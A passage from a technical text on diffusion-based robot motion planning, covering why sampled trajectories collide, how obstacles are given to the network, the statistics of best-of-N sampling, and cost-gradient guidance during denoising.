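A diffusion model can avoid this because, as explained earlier, it gives more weight to the routes that match the current noisy trajectory. Let the vector m hold the sideways offsets of the left-hand route at all its waypoints, so that −m is the right-hand route. If the demonstrations are evenly split, the odds that the noisy trajectory xᵢ came from the left-hand route are

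exp( 2√ᾱᵢ · (m · xᵢ) / (1 − ᾱᵢ) ) to 1

Every waypoint contributes to the dot product m · xᵢ. Suppose ᾱᵢ = 0.5 and the noisy trajectory came from the left. With a single waypoint at an offset of 0.5, the exponent averages 0.5, which gives odds of only 1.6 to 1. With 20 such waypoints, it averages 10, and the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1. A model that denoises the whole trajectory at once therefore settles early on the same side for every waypoint.

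When a planner draws each action separately, neighbouring actions can come from different routes. Chi and colleagues compared methods on a task where a robot has to go around a T-shaped block, on the left or the right, before pushing it. Their diffusion policy went left in some runs and right in others, but kept to one side within each run. Two earlier methods favoured one side, and a third, whose consecutive actions were inconsistent, failed to commit to either.

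### Why collision-free examples don't prevent collisions

A planner that can represent several routes can still fail in tight spaces. *Cascaded Diffusion Models for Neural Motion Planning* (Sharma, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) compares Diffuser with Motion Policy Networks (MπNets), a network that predicts an arm's motion one step at a time and is trained with squared error. In a two-dimensional navigation task, Diffuser succeeded 82.4 percent of the time and MπNets 71.0 percent. On the harder of two test sets for a seven-joint arm, Diffuser's success rate was lower than that of MπNets, 68.1 percent compared with 75.1 percent, mostly because its plans hit obstacles. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion, since MπNets is also trained with a penalty for collisions.

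A diffusion model can produce collisions by putting some probability between the routes. This can happen in the post example, where the trajectory is again treated as a single offset. Near the end of denoising, at ᾱᵢ = 0.99, the exact clean estimate switches from −0.48 to 0.48 as xᵢ goes from −0.04 to 0.04. Neural networks tend to approximate such a jump with a gentler slope. For some xᵢ, the network's clean estimate then lies inside the post when it should lie well to one side, so the remaining steps may leave the sample there.

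Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, observed this effect and named it mode interpolation. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow peaks, at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The point halfway between neighbouring peaks is ten standard deviations from both, so the training data contained nothing there. Yet some of the 100 million samples the model generated fell between the peaks. This happened less often with more training data, more denoising steps or a greater distance between the peaks. In a two-dimensional version with 25 peaks, it happened only between nearest neighbours.

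Aithal and colleagues experimented with numbers and images, so their results don't show how often mode interpolation causes robot collisions. If the same pattern holds for trajectories, collisions should be most likely with thin obstacles, because the routes on either side of them are close together. Using fewer denoising steps to save time, as MPD does by sampling with 15 instead of 100, could also make the problem worse.

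Mode interpolation may be possible to detect. During the last denoising steps, the model's estimates of the clean sample varied unusually strongly for bad samples. In the synthetic tests, a filter based on this variation removed more than 95 percent of the bad samples and kept 96 percent of the good ones. The filter probably wouldn't catch a trajectory that closely resembles the examples but runs into a new obstacle.

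Many collisions have a simpler cause. Good examples often have little clearance, because shortening a path tends to bring it close to obstacles. A small error toward an obstacle can then cause a collision, and the noise-prediction loss doesn't penalize this error more than one away from the obstacle. Sharma and colleagues found that many collisions in their tests were very slight, and that the best solutions nearly touched the obstacles.

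Demonstrations from careful experts don't by themselves ensure that a diffusion planner avoids collisions. Yu and colleagues collected theirs from reinforcement-learning policies trained with a 500-point penalty for a collision and a 500-point reward for reaching the target. They then trained a diffusion model to imitate these policies with the ordinary noise-prediction loss, which has no collision penalty, so the model learns about collisions only indirectly, from what the experts did.

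### Obstacles absent from the training data

A prior can also reproduce its examples accurately and still generate trajectories that collide because the scene has changed. Carvalho and colleagues tested this in six scenes, using starts and goals that were not in the training data. They set 100 problems per scene and sampled 100 trajectories per problem, then added obstacles and repeated the test.

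They report two main measures. The valid fraction is the share of sampled trajectories that are valid. Batch success is the share of problems with at least one valid trajectory among the 100 candidates, so a high score is much easier to achieve than on the valid fraction.

In one two-dimensional scene, a point robot can get from top to bottom only through a very small passage. The prior alone had a batch success of 95 percent there. This fell to 8 percent after Carvalho and colleagues added obstacles, meaning that all 100 candidates failed in 92 of the 100 problems. In the warehouse scene, the prior's batch success was 97 percent without added objects, and its valid fraction was 18.4 percent with them.

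These drops occur because MPD's network receives no information about obstacles, so adding some doesn't change the distribution of its samples. If a fraction v of the samples is valid in the original scene, and a fraction c of those also misses the new obstacles, the new valid fraction is v · c. This can't be higher than v, and how far it falls depends on where the new obstacles are. In the narrow-passage scene, the samples have to go through the same small opening, so a few badly placed obstacles could block nearly all of them.

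The same thing happened on a real arm. A person guided it through about 100 motions that moved a tea box from a small shelf to a large one, and Carvalho and colleagues added small random variations to get about 4,000 examples. When they put cereal and tea boxes in the way, none of the prior's trajectories was valid.

Carvalho and colleagues didn't intend MPD's prior to handle new obstacles on its own. In the warehouse scene with added objects, cost gradients raised the fraction of valid trajectories from 18.4 to 73.5 percent. They defend training for a single scene by arguing that warehouse shelves rarely move and that a model for many layouts would need far more data.

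### Making the scene an input

Other groups have collected the data for many layouts, and they differ mainly in how they describe the scene to the network. Sandra, Vanroye and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Multi-Modal Motion Planning Using Context-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, describe it as a list of simple shapes. Their model, CAMPD, represents a sphere by its radius and the three coordinates of its centre, and a box by its position, size and orientation. A small network converts each shape into a vector, and an attention mechanism weights these vectors and combines them with the trajectory's features. Attention works with any number of vectors, so the number of obstacles can vary.

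During training, Sandra and colleagues leave out the obstacle list a third of the time, so the network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. At sampling time they combine the two predictions:

ε̂′ = (1 + w) · ε̂(with obstacles) − w · ε̂(without obstacles)

This technique, classifier-free guidance, amplifies the obstacles' effect on the model's prediction and needs no cost function. In 1,000 new scenes with up to ten spheres, the fraction of valid trajectories rose from 79.4 percent at a guidance weight of w = 1 to 82.8 percent at w = 2, then fell to 67.9 percent at w = 5.

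With 100 candidates per problem, CAMPD's batch success in these scenes was 97.5 percent at w = 1, compared with 86.6 percent for the planner that produced its training data, a combination of RRT-Connect and an optimizer. Sandra and colleagues also compared CAMPD with MPD in another 600 scenes, where some obstacles were the same every time. CAMPD had a valid fraction of 73.3 percent and MPD 59.6 percent, even though only MPD had trained with the fixed obstacles. CAMPD took 0.07 seconds to generate 100 trajectories, while MPD took 3.2 seconds because it spends most of its time computing cost gradients.

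A list of exact obstacle shapes is hard to obtain from a camera, so Sharma and colleagues instead use a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces of the obstacles. They also divide the work between two diffusion models. The first generates a sparse sequence of subgoals for the whole motion, and the second fills in the motion between them. A program then checks the result for collisions and runs the second model again on the stretches that collide.

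During training, the method adds a collision loss to the diffusion loss, but only for the late stages of denoising, when the trajectory has little noise left. On the harder arm test set, it solved 85.1 percent of the problems with the final repair and 82.7 percent without it, both well above Diffuser's 68.1 percent.

*GeoSDF-Diff* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the network a map of signed distances. The robot is a point in a square of side 2, and the map is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. At each denoising step, the model looks up features of the map, at several resolutions, at the current position of every control point. The coarse features show which way is open, and the fine ones show how close the nearest obstacle is. The network learns how to weight the resolutions at each noise level.

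Li and colleagues also penalize clearances below 0.02 during training. For each of 64 points qⱼ along the clean estimate, they compute the shortfall

rⱼ = max(0, 0.02 − d(qⱼ))

and average the squares. This average can hide a short collision. A path that goes 0.03 deep into an obstacle at two points gets the same penalty as one that keeps a clearance of about 0.011 throughout and hits nothing. They therefore add a second penalty that puts more weight on the largest shortfalls, and they increase its weight if violations persist. Both penalties count less at high noise levels, where the clean estimate is blurred.

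In the tests, a trajectory succeeds if all 64 points have a clearance of at least 0.02. The average path is about 2.08 long, so neighbouring points are about 0.033 apart, which is less than the sum of their clearances (at least 0.04). By the segment test described earlier, the straight segments between them are therefore normally clear too, barring errors in the distance map.

The average success rate was 65.2 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for MPD and 36.7 percent for PRESTO, a diffusion planner with a more compact description of the obstacles. It fell to 52.5 percent with only one map resolution and to 60.7 percent without the second penalty, so how the network receives the map mattered more than that penalty. Li and colleagues report no version without any collision penalty, so the total effect of penalizing collisions in training remains unclear.

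| Model | Scene input | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMPD (Sandra and colleagues) | Spheres | 113,469 trajectories in 2,400 scenes | Arm, 1,000 new sphere scenes | 97.5% batch success with 100 candidates, 79.4% valid fraction |
| CAMPD (Sandra and colleagues) | Simple solids | 1 million trajectories in 200,000 scenes | Arm, MπNets test set | 90.7% batch success with 12 candidates, 98.3% with 64 |
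| Cascaded diffusion (Sharma and colleagues) | Point cloud | 6.4 million trajectories | Arm, 1,800 problems from the harder MπNets set | 85.1% of problems solved |
| GeoSDF-Diff (Li and colleagues) | Signed distance map | 10,000 trajectories in 1,000 scenes | Point robot, 5,000 problems in more crowded scenes | 65.2% of trajectories |

The robots, scenes and measures in the table differ too much to rank the models. The test scenes also differ in how unfamiliar they are to the models. Sandra and colleagues drew the 200,000 training scenes for the MπNets test from the same distribution as the test scenes, and they left enough room between the spheres in their sphere scenes for the arm to pass. Their results show that CAMPD can handle new arrangements of familiar kinds of obstacles.

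Li and colleagues ran a harder test of generalization, using generated scenes with twice as many obstacles as the training scenes and a different layout. The success rate was 86.1 percent in one type of crowded scene and 38.6 percent in another, where obstacles formed square clusters. Sharma and colleagues also report that their model had difficulty with scenes that were very different from its training scenes and contained new object shapes.

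Classical search had no such difficulty in either study. RRT-Connect followed by an optimizer solved 99.6 percent of the problems in Li and colleagues' study. Sampling-based planning solved every problem in the harder arm test set, but that set included only problems that a classical planner could solve. Sampling-based planning took 16.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.7 seconds for cascaded diffusion.

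## Sampling many trajectories and keeping one that works

A diffusion planner whose samples sometimes collide can still be useful, because checking a trajectory is much easier than finding one. A planner can therefore generate many candidates from different noise and discard the bad ones. This is known as best-of-N sampling, and it has four steps:

1. Draw N independent noise vectors and denoise them, usually as one batch on a graphics processor (GPU).
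2. Check every candidate against the obstacles and the robot's limits.
3. Discard the candidates that fail.
4. Choose one of the others and execute it.

If every candidate fails, the planner can draw another batch, call a different planner or report failure. If it reports failure, a robot arm at rest can stay where it is, but a fast-moving car still needs some plan.

The criterion in the last step depends on the task. Carvalho and colleagues leave it to the user and suggest the shortest trajectory or the one that ends closest to the target hand pose. In *Accelerating Human-Aware Robot Trajectory Generation via Diffusion and Consistency Distillation*, Ham, Kim and Kim (2026) plan motions for an arm that reaches toward a person's hand. They generate 150 candidates and prefer the one whose final position has the highest manipulability, a measure of how freely the robot's hand can move from there.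 Some planners use larger batches. The arm planner in *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (2026), for example, runs 500 denoising processes in parallel.

Every trajectory the planner returns has passed the check. If the check is exact, a badly trained network can make the planner more often fail to return a trajectory, but it can't make the returned trajectories less safe.

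### Two ways to count success

For a test with M problems and N candidates for each, the two measures from the MPD tests are

valid fraction = (number of valid candidates) / (M · N)

batch success = (number of problems with at least one valid candidate) / M

Each solved problem has at least one valid candidate and at most N, so

valid fraction ≤ batch success ≤ N · valid fraction

With 100 candidates per problem, a valid fraction of 1 percent is therefore compatible with any batch success from 1 to 100 percent.

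The gap between batch success and valid fraction can be large in practice. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested planners for teams of robots from 100 sets of starting positions, with 128 candidates for each. Each candidate contains the whole team's trajectories and is valid only if no robot hits an obstacle or another robot and all robots keep to a speed limit. With eight robots on the Conveyor map, an earlier method, PCD-SHD, had a batch success of 94 percent but a valid fraction of only 4.8 percent, so reporting either number alone would give a misleading picture of its reliability.

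Carvalho and colleagues use "success rate" to mean batch success, while Li and colleagues use it to mean the share of valid trajectories, so readers have to check which one a paper reports. Ham and colleagues report success rates of 98 to 100 percent, but they count a candidate as successful when the hand ends within 5 cm and 10 degrees of its target, so these figures don't show how many candidates avoided collisions.

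A model that makes little use of obstacle information can also have a high batch success rate, because if its samples vary enough, a few will avoid an obstacle by chance. *Keypoint-based Diffusion for Robotic Motion Planning on the NICOL Robot* (2025) counts a problem as solved if at least one plan in the batch reaches the target without a collision. Some of the plans make a nearly optimal detour around an obstacle, while others in the same batch do not adjust for it, which suggests that the network makes little use of its point cloud of the scene.

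The valid fraction matters for safety when the check is imperfect. Suppose the check wrongly passes 1 percent of colliding trajectories and the valid fraction is 1 percent. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are valid and 9,900 collide, and 99 of the colliding ones pass. About half of the accepted trajectories would collide. With the same check and a valid fraction of 73.5 percent, about 0.4 percent would.

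### How many samples are enough

Let p be the probability that a single candidate is valid, and suppose the candidates are independent. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one valid candidate is

1 − (1 − p)^N

To keep the chance of an empty batch at or below δ, the planner needs (1 − p)^N ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

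N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

If p is the chance that a single sampled trajectory works, keeping the chance that none work to 0.1 percent requires 66 samples at p = 0.1 and 688 at p = 0.01. When p is small, the required number is roughly 6.9/p, so halving p doubles the number of samples. Tightening the target has a smaller effect. At p = 0.1, going from 0.1 to 0.01 percent raises the number from 66 to 88.

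If each candidate has probability p of being valid, a planner that draws them one at a time and stops at the first valid one needs 1/p candidates on average, or 10 when p = 0.1. A larger batch helps when more candidates than average are needed, and it suits hardware that processes many at once.

### Candidates that fail together

These formulas can greatly overstate the reliability of best-of-N sampling. In the warehouse scene with added objects, 73.5 percent of MPD's trajectories were valid, and the planner found at least one valid trajectory for 96 of the 100 problems. If every candidate independently had a 73.5 percent chance of being valid, a batch of 100 would fail with probability 0.265^100, or about 10^(−58), far below the observed 4 percent.

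The candidates for any one problem are independent because each starts from its own noise. But the probability p that a candidate succeeds varies between problems, so it is a mistake to use the average p for all of them. If an added box blocks the route that the prior makes most likely, p may be close to zero for that problem, and nearly all its candidates will fail even if the model does well on other problems.

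A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose p varies evenly between 0 and 1 from problem to problem. Its average is 0.5, for which the formula asks for 10 samples to bring the failure rate down to 0.1 percent. Averaged over the problems, though, the chance of an empty batch is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

so the planner actually needs 999. The failure rate falls in proportion to 1/N here, where a fixed p would make it fall exponentially. If a share of the problems has p = 0, the failure rate never drops below that share.

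Some of the four warehouse problems may have had no solution, since added objects can block access to a goal. Carvalho and colleagues don't report whether another planner could solve them. If all four were impossible, MPD solved all the others.

In a test by Giaretta and colleagues with four robots on a map called Highways, 16.2 percent of the samples from the unguided planner Diffuser were valid. If each sample succeeded independently at that rate, about one batch of 128 in seven billion would have no valid samples, but 46 percent had none. Unsolvable starts can't explain these failures, because the group's own method, DiRecT, found a valid candidate for all 100 starts.

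The spread of the results points to the same cause. If p had been 16.2 percent for every start, chance alone would have made the valid fraction vary by about 3 percentage points between starts. The reported standard deviation is 30.5 points, so Diffuser must have produced valid trajectories often from some starts and almost never from others.

| Test | Candidates | Valid fraction | Batch success | Batch success if p were the same for every problem |
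|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPD, arm among added objects (Carvalho and colleagues) | 100 | 73.5% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| Diffuser, 4 robots on Highways (Giaretta and colleagues) | 128 | 16.2% | 54% | over 99.99% |
| PCD-SHD, 8 robots on Conveyor (Giaretta and colleagues) | 128 | 4.8% | 94% | 99.8% |
| PCD-SHD, 20 robots on Highways (Giaretta and colleagues) | 128 | 1.2% | 43% | 79% |

Batch success was lower than the formula predicts in all four tests, by very different amounts. PCD-SHD's valid fraction on Conveyor was less than a third of Diffuser's on Highways, but PCD-SHD solved a far larger share of its problems because its few valid samples were spread more evenly over the starts. Predicting batch success from the valid fraction therefore requires knowing how that fraction varies between problems, which few papers report.

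### What happens when planners draw more samples

If hard problems are the main limit on batch success, the success rate should level off as N grows. *C-Free-Uniform* (2025) measured success rates over an unusually wide range of batch sizes. Its sampler also uses a map of the surroundings to generate many trajectories for a mobile robot, although it isn't a diffusion model. A trial succeeds if at least one trajectory reaches the goal without a collision. The paper reports 3,000 trials for each batch size, ten on each of 300 maps.

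| Trajectories | C-Free-Uniform | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| 512 | 56.4% | 6.4% |
| 1,024 | 62.8% | 7.3% |
| 4,096 | 74.8% | 9.0% |

If every trial had been equally hard, the first column in the table would have reached 99 percent by 1,024 trajectories, and MPPI, a standard controller that makes random changes to a sequence of commands, would have reached 80 percent by 4,096. A better sampler can improve results far more than a bigger batch. C-Free-Uniform did nearly five times as well with 128 trajectories as MPPI did with 4,096.

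Results for diffusion planners depend on how familiar the scenes are. On scenes like those in its training data, CAMPD's batch success rose 7.6 points when it drew 64 candidates instead of 12. In *Multi-Agent Formation Navigation Using Diffusion-Based Trajectory Generation* (2026), a planner succeeded in 26 percent of unseen environments when it sampled ten action sequences and took the safest, compared with 25 percent when it sampled one. Ten independent attempts with a 25 percent success rate would have produced at least one success 94 percent of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since the robot has to choose well many times in a row to complete a run, but the extra candidates evidently added little.

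*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) reports an equally flat curve for a robot arm. On a stacking task, a method that samples plans and selects one scored 61.3 with six samples and 61.7 with 24. On a placing task, its score rose only from 30.2 with six samples to 32.2 with 18. These scores depend on the selection as well as the samples, so a flat curve may also mean that the batch contained good plans but the planner chose others.

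Another option is to divide the same computation unevenly among candidates. Best-of-N sampling denoises every candidate to the end, even those that are clearly going wrong halfway through. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) compares it with a search that scores samples during denoising and uses the scores to decide how to continue. The tests used teams of 4 or 16 robots, with 64 problems in each of four settings. At the largest computing budget, the search solved 84.8 percent of the problems, while best-of-N sampling solved 67.6 percent. At small budgets, the search did worse than two other search methods, probably because scoring takes computation.

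### Why robot teams need so many samples

Teams are hard for best-of-N sampling because a single collision between any two robots spoils the whole candidate. A team of R robots has R(R − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair avoids a collision with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the whole candidate is clear is

q^(R(R − 1)/2)

If each pair of robots independently avoids collision with probability q = 0.95, a candidate for four robots (6 pairs) has a 74 percent chance of being collision-free. The chance falls to 3.4 percent for twelve robots (66 pairs) and about 1 in 17,000 for twenty (190 pairs). To keep the risk of a batch with no collision-free candidate to 0.1 percent, the planner would need 201 candidates for twelve robots and about 118,000 for twenty.

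The results of Giaretta and colleagues on their Empty map allow a rough test of this formula. Diffuser denoises each robot's trajectory without regard to the others, and 61.7 percent of its samples were valid with four robots. This gives q = 0.923, so the formula predicts 10.5 percent with eight robots and 0.5 percent with twelve. The measured values were 9.4 and 1.0 percent, and no sample was valid with sixteen robots.

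A few hundred samples may not be enough for twelve robots, even though the formula fits the averages well. The 1.0 percent average had a standard deviation of 9.9 points across the 100 starts, which is almost exactly what would result if nearly every candidate were valid from one start and none were valid from the other 99. On an empty map, each robot probably takes much the same route every time, so the starting positions largely determine whether two robots collide. A larger batch would then mostly repeat the same collisions, and the planner would have to coordinate the robots in some other way.

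### What a large batch costs

The cost of a batch has four parts:

- **Denoising.** N candidates with K steps each need N · K passes through the network. MPD uses 15 steps, so 100 candidates take 1,500 passes, and the 688 needed at p = 0.01 take 10,320.
- **Collision checks.** MPD evaluates each curve at 128 points, which makes 12,800 arm positions for 100 candidates. If 50 spheres represent the arm, that is 640,000 distance look-ups for a single evaluation of the batch.
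- **Memory.** The trajectories themselves are small. A hundred of them, with 128 points and seven joints, take up about a third of a megabyte. The network's intermediate results and the sphere positions take more, and all of it grows in proportion to N.
- **Delay.** Even a batch of one takes K steps, one after another.

Computing an exact certificate takes about a second per plan, which is too slow for a whole batch. The planner can instead run a fast check on every candidate, certify only the preferred one, and move on to the next if certification fails.

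Sampling a large batch on a GPU can take little more time than sampling one trajectory. Carvalho and colleagues ran MPD with batches of 1, 10 and 100 on 100 problems from their hardest task, an arm among spheres with extra obstacles. Success rose with batch size while computing time stayed almost constant, and even the batch of 100 took less time than running RRT-Connect once and optimizing its path. The shortest valid trajectory also tended to be shorter in larger batches, since the planner had more to choose from. On their hardware, 100 candidates took about 0.56 seconds. Denoising took only 0.057 seconds of that, and computing cost gradients took most of the rest.

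A desktop GPU can generate a hundred candidates in parallel with little added time, but 118,000 would fully occupy it, and beyond that point more candidates take more time. A mobile robot may have a much smaller processor and also need it for its cameras. Even when extra candidates take no extra time, they help little if p, the probability that a candidate works, is close to zero.

Delay can be a problem even at moderate batch sizes. Ham and colleagues needed 5.7 seconds to generate their 150 candidates by ordinary diffusion on a recent desktop GPU. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers more than 8 metres. Xue and colleagues point out that estimating the uncertainty of a forecast of how people will move by repeated sampling can be too slow for a robot that reacts continuously, even with a GPU, and that using fewer samples makes the estimate worse.

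Ham and colleagues shortened the delay with consistency distillation, which trains a second network to reach the clean trajectory in a few large steps. During training, the original network moves a noisy trajectory to a lower noise level. The second network learns to give the same clean estimate from the noisier version as a slowly updated copy of itself gives from the less noisy one. Once its estimates agree across noise levels, it can skip most of the denoising steps.

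The distilled network needed only four steps and generated 150 candidates in less than 0.1 seconds. The share of scenes in which the arm reached its target hardly changed. But a measure of the motion's jerk rose by 264 percent, compared with 9.6 percent when the training loss also penalized jerk. The people in these simulations stood still, so it is not yet known how much the shorter delay helps when people move.

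### When the best-looking plan is impossible

Many diffusion planners from reinforcement learning rank candidate plans with a critic, a network trained to predict how much reward a plan will earn. They do not explicitly check for collisions. The robot executes the first action of the highest-ranked plan and then plans again.

A larger batch can make this kind of selection less reliable. Suppose 1 percent of the candidates cut through a wall, and the critic ranks these above all others because they reach the goal sooner. By the same formula used for finding at least one valid candidate, the chance that the batch contains at least one such shortcut is 39 percent with 50 candidates and over 99 percent with 500. The critic's errors don't cancel out, because choosing the highest score favours plans that the critic overrates.

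Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, address this with a second score for whether the robot could carry out the start of the plan. Their method, SAGE, leaves the diffusion model and the critic unchanged and trains two further networks on the same recorded data. The first, an encoder, turns each state into a vector z. It learns to do so by predicting the vectors of later states from a partly hidden stretch of earlier ones. The second, f, predicts the next vector from the current vector and action. For a plan with actions a, SAGE then computes an energy over the first K transitions:

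E = (1/K) · Σₖ ‖f(zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁

The sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The energy is low if, judging by the recorded data, the planned actions would lead to the planned states, and high if, for example, the plan has the robot jump to the far side of a wall.

At each decision, SAGE works as follows:

1. The diffusion model generates 50 candidates, with 20 denoising steps each.
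2. SAGE computes the energy of each candidate's first 10 transitions.
3. It discards the fifth of the candidates with the highest energy.
4. From the rest, it picks the candidate with the highest value of J − 0.1 · E, where J is the critic's score.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the energy detects impossible transitions by shuffling the actions within a short stretch of recorded trajectories. The energy rose sharply in that stretch and stayed normal elsewhere. A randomly chosen corrupted step had a higher energy than a randomly chosen intact one 94 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the type of task. In a maze with 500 candidate plans per decision, selecting with the critic alone could yield plans that crossed walls or left the maze. SAGE suppressed these plans without making the remaining ones less varied.

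SAGE improved overall performance modestly. Across 18 standard simulated tasks, with 500 runs of each, the average score rose from 95.59 to 97.69, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The gain was largest for a robot arm in a kitchen, at 3.75 points. In the point-robot mazes it was 1.47 points, small enough to be due to chance, partly because the scores there were already close to the maximum. SAGE increased computing time by 6.8 percent.

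The scores measure reward, so they don't show how many collisions SAGE prevented. The design also has safety gaps. SAGE discards a fixed fifth of the candidates, so if half of them are impossible, many remain with only a small penalty. Its check covers 10 of the plan's 32 steps, and Lu and colleagues found that checking 20 or more could make results worse because prediction errors build up.

The energy also reflects only the recorded data, as the learned prior does, so a plan that drives through a new obstacle could have a very low energy. A planner with a map should therefore check the candidates geometrically for collisions before ranking them, and use a learned score like SAGE's for what the map doesn't cover, such as whether the robot can carry out the planned motion.

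## Steering samples away from obstacles with cost gradients

When almost none of the prior's samples fit the current scene, guidance can change the samples. During denoising, the planner repeatedly moves the trajectory in the direction that lowers a cost, such as a penalty for overlapping an obstacle. This makes collisions with test-time obstacles less likely but doesn't guarantee that the trajectory avoids them.

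### The extra term in the denoising step

Guidance aims to sample from the learned prior multiplied by a factor that falls as the cost rises:

p_guided(x₀) ∝ p(x₀) · exp(−λC(x₀))

Here C is the cost of a trajectory and λ is a positive weight. With λ = 1, the probability of a trajectory with cost 3, relative to one with zero cost, falls to about 5 percent of its original value.

Each ordinary reverse step draws xᵢ₋₁ from a Gaussian. Its variance is σᵢ², and its mean μᵢ is the reverse-step formula without the noise term. Carvalho and colleagues follow a derivation from image generation, where similar gradients steer samples toward a chosen class of image. They multiply the Gaussian by exp(−λC(xᵢ₋₁)) and approximate the cost near μᵢ by a linear function:

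C(x) ≈ C(μᵢ) + (x − μᵢ) · ∇C(μᵢ)

Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product is then

−‖x − μᵢ‖² / (2σᵢ²) − λ(x − μᵢ) · ∇C(μᵢ)

Completing the square gives, apart from another constant,

−‖x − (μᵢ − λσᵢ²∇C(μᵢ))‖² / (2σᵢ²)

This is a Gaussian with the same variance and a shifted mean, so the guided step is

xᵢ₋₁ = μᵢ − λσᵢ²∇C(μᵢ) + σᵢz

The linear approximation is good when the Gaussian is narrow, as it is late in denoising. The derivation also uses the cost of a noisy trajectory in place of the cost of the clean trajectory it will become. The two costs can differ greatly early in denoising, since a noisy trajectory may jump in and out of obstacles that the final one avoids. The exact factor is the average of exp(−λC(x₀)) over all clean trajectories that xᵢ₋₁ could lead to, which usually takes too much computation.

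### How MPD guides a trajectory

MPD covers the arm with spheres and computes its collision cost from the signed distance d. A sphere of radius r centred at x adds

max(0, r + m − d(x))

where m is a safety margin. With a radius of 5 cm and a margin of 2 cm, a sphere centred 4 cm from a shelf adds 3 cm. The planner sums this over all the spheres at 128 points along the curve. When someone puts a new box in the scene, the planner takes the smaller of the old distance and the distance to the box at each point.

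The gradient of d at a sphere points away from the nearest surface. The planner converts this gradient into changes in the joint angles and then in the B-spline control points. Each control point affects only a nearby part of the path, so correcting a collision halfway along does not move the ends. The total cost also penalizes collisions between parts of the arm, joint-limit violations, errors in the hand's final pose, and high velocities and accelerations.

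Carvalho and colleagues depart from the derived formula in several ways. The factor σᵢ² falls to zero during denoising, so guidance would fade just as the trajectory takes its final shape, and they drop it. They also multiply the network's noise estimate by 0.25 to weaken the prior's pull toward familiar routes. In each of the last three of 15 denoising steps, MPD works as follows:

1. It computes the mean μᵢ with the weakened noise estimate.
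2. It converts the control points into arm positions and computes the gradient of the total cost.
3. It moves the control points against the gradient.
4. It clips the result so that no coordinate differs from its value in μᵢ by more than 0.15.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken four gradient steps.

The coordinates run from −1 to 1, so the clipping limit is 7.5 percent of the full range. This limit keeps the trajectory close to those that are likely under the learned distribution. Carvalho and colleagues leave the earlier denoising steps unguided because the gradient has little effect on a very noisy trajectory. Because of these changes, the samples no longer follow the guided distribution exactly, and the weights become settings to tune.

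### What guidance gains

The increase from 18.4 to 73.5 percent valid trajectories in the warehouse scene with added objects depended on the prior as well as on guidance. When Carvalho and colleagues optimized the same costs starting from random curves around a straight line, batch success was 67.8 percent, compared with 96 percent for MPD.

They also tested whether the gradients have to act during denoising. For comparison, they let the model finish its samples and then had an optimizer apply the same number of gradient steps. On the real arm that moved tea boxes between shelves, 78 percent of the guided samples were valid, compared with 37 percent when the optimizer ran afterwards. Both methods found at least one valid trajectory every time.

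Carvalho and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of freeing a finished trajectory once much of it lies inside an obstacle. During denoising, the network can readjust the whole path after each set of pushes, so a push on a few points can lead to a different smooth route. However, the optimizer had only 12 gradient steps, and more steps might have closed the gap.

Each of the 12 gradient steps takes roughly 0.04 seconds for a batch of 100. MPD takes 0.56 seconds for the whole batch, and the unguided model could generate about a thousand candidates in that time. Generating more candidates might be better when the prior often succeeds, but not when a new object blocks nearly all of the prior's routes.

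### Where gradients push the wrong way

Suppose a round robot of radius 5 cm is midway between two posts whose surfaces are 8 cm apart, so it overlaps each post by 1 cm. If the cost adds the two overlaps, moving the robot 0.5 cm sideways raises one overlap to 1.5 cm and lowers the other to 0.5 cm, and the total stays at 2 cm. The sideways gradient is therefore zero, however large the cost's weight. Weighting the posts differently only pushes the robot further into the post with the smaller weight. MPD's signed distance counts only the nearest obstacle, so its gradient reverses at the midline and can push the robot back and forth.

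The robot has to go around both posts, but no small sideways move brings it closer to doing so. *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise* (2026) describes the same problem for robots that follow a sum of attractive and repulsive gradients. When two gradients oppose each other, the robot stalls however they are weighted. The paper's method moves the robot at right angles to the obstacle's gradient until the conflict ends.

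A path through the middle of an obstacle causes the same problem that CHOMP has with thin obstacles. If a straight path crosses the centre of a round post, the gradient pushes the waypoints inside the post forward or back along the path, but not sideways. If the path misses the centre by 1 cm, only a tenth of the push on a waypoint 10 cm from the centre is sideways.

Obstacles with pockets, such as a C-shaped wall, are also difficult because the gradient can trap a path inside them. *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of MPD in two-dimensional mazes. MPD solved 77.9 percent of the problems with six square obstacles and 44.4 percent of those with seven concave obstacles. BIT*, a sampling-based planner, solved all the problems in both sets.

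### Too weak or too strong

In *CAPE*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled a few trajectories at each of three guidance weights in a real planning task. At 0.2, guidance was too weak to steer the trajectories clear of the obstacles. At 0.5, gradients around the central obstacle pulled neighbouring waypoints in opposite directions, and the trajectories still collided. At 1.0, the trajectories curved so sharply that the robot couldn't have followed them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to denoising drawing samples toward common trajectories while guidance pushes them toward rare ones.

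A small calculation shows why one weight can't suit every case. Suppose a post of radius 10 cm now stands where the example trajectories used to pass. Their sideways offset y from its centre follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. If the cost is the depth inside the post, 10 − |y|, the guided density there is proportional to

exp(−y²/(2s²) + λ|y|)

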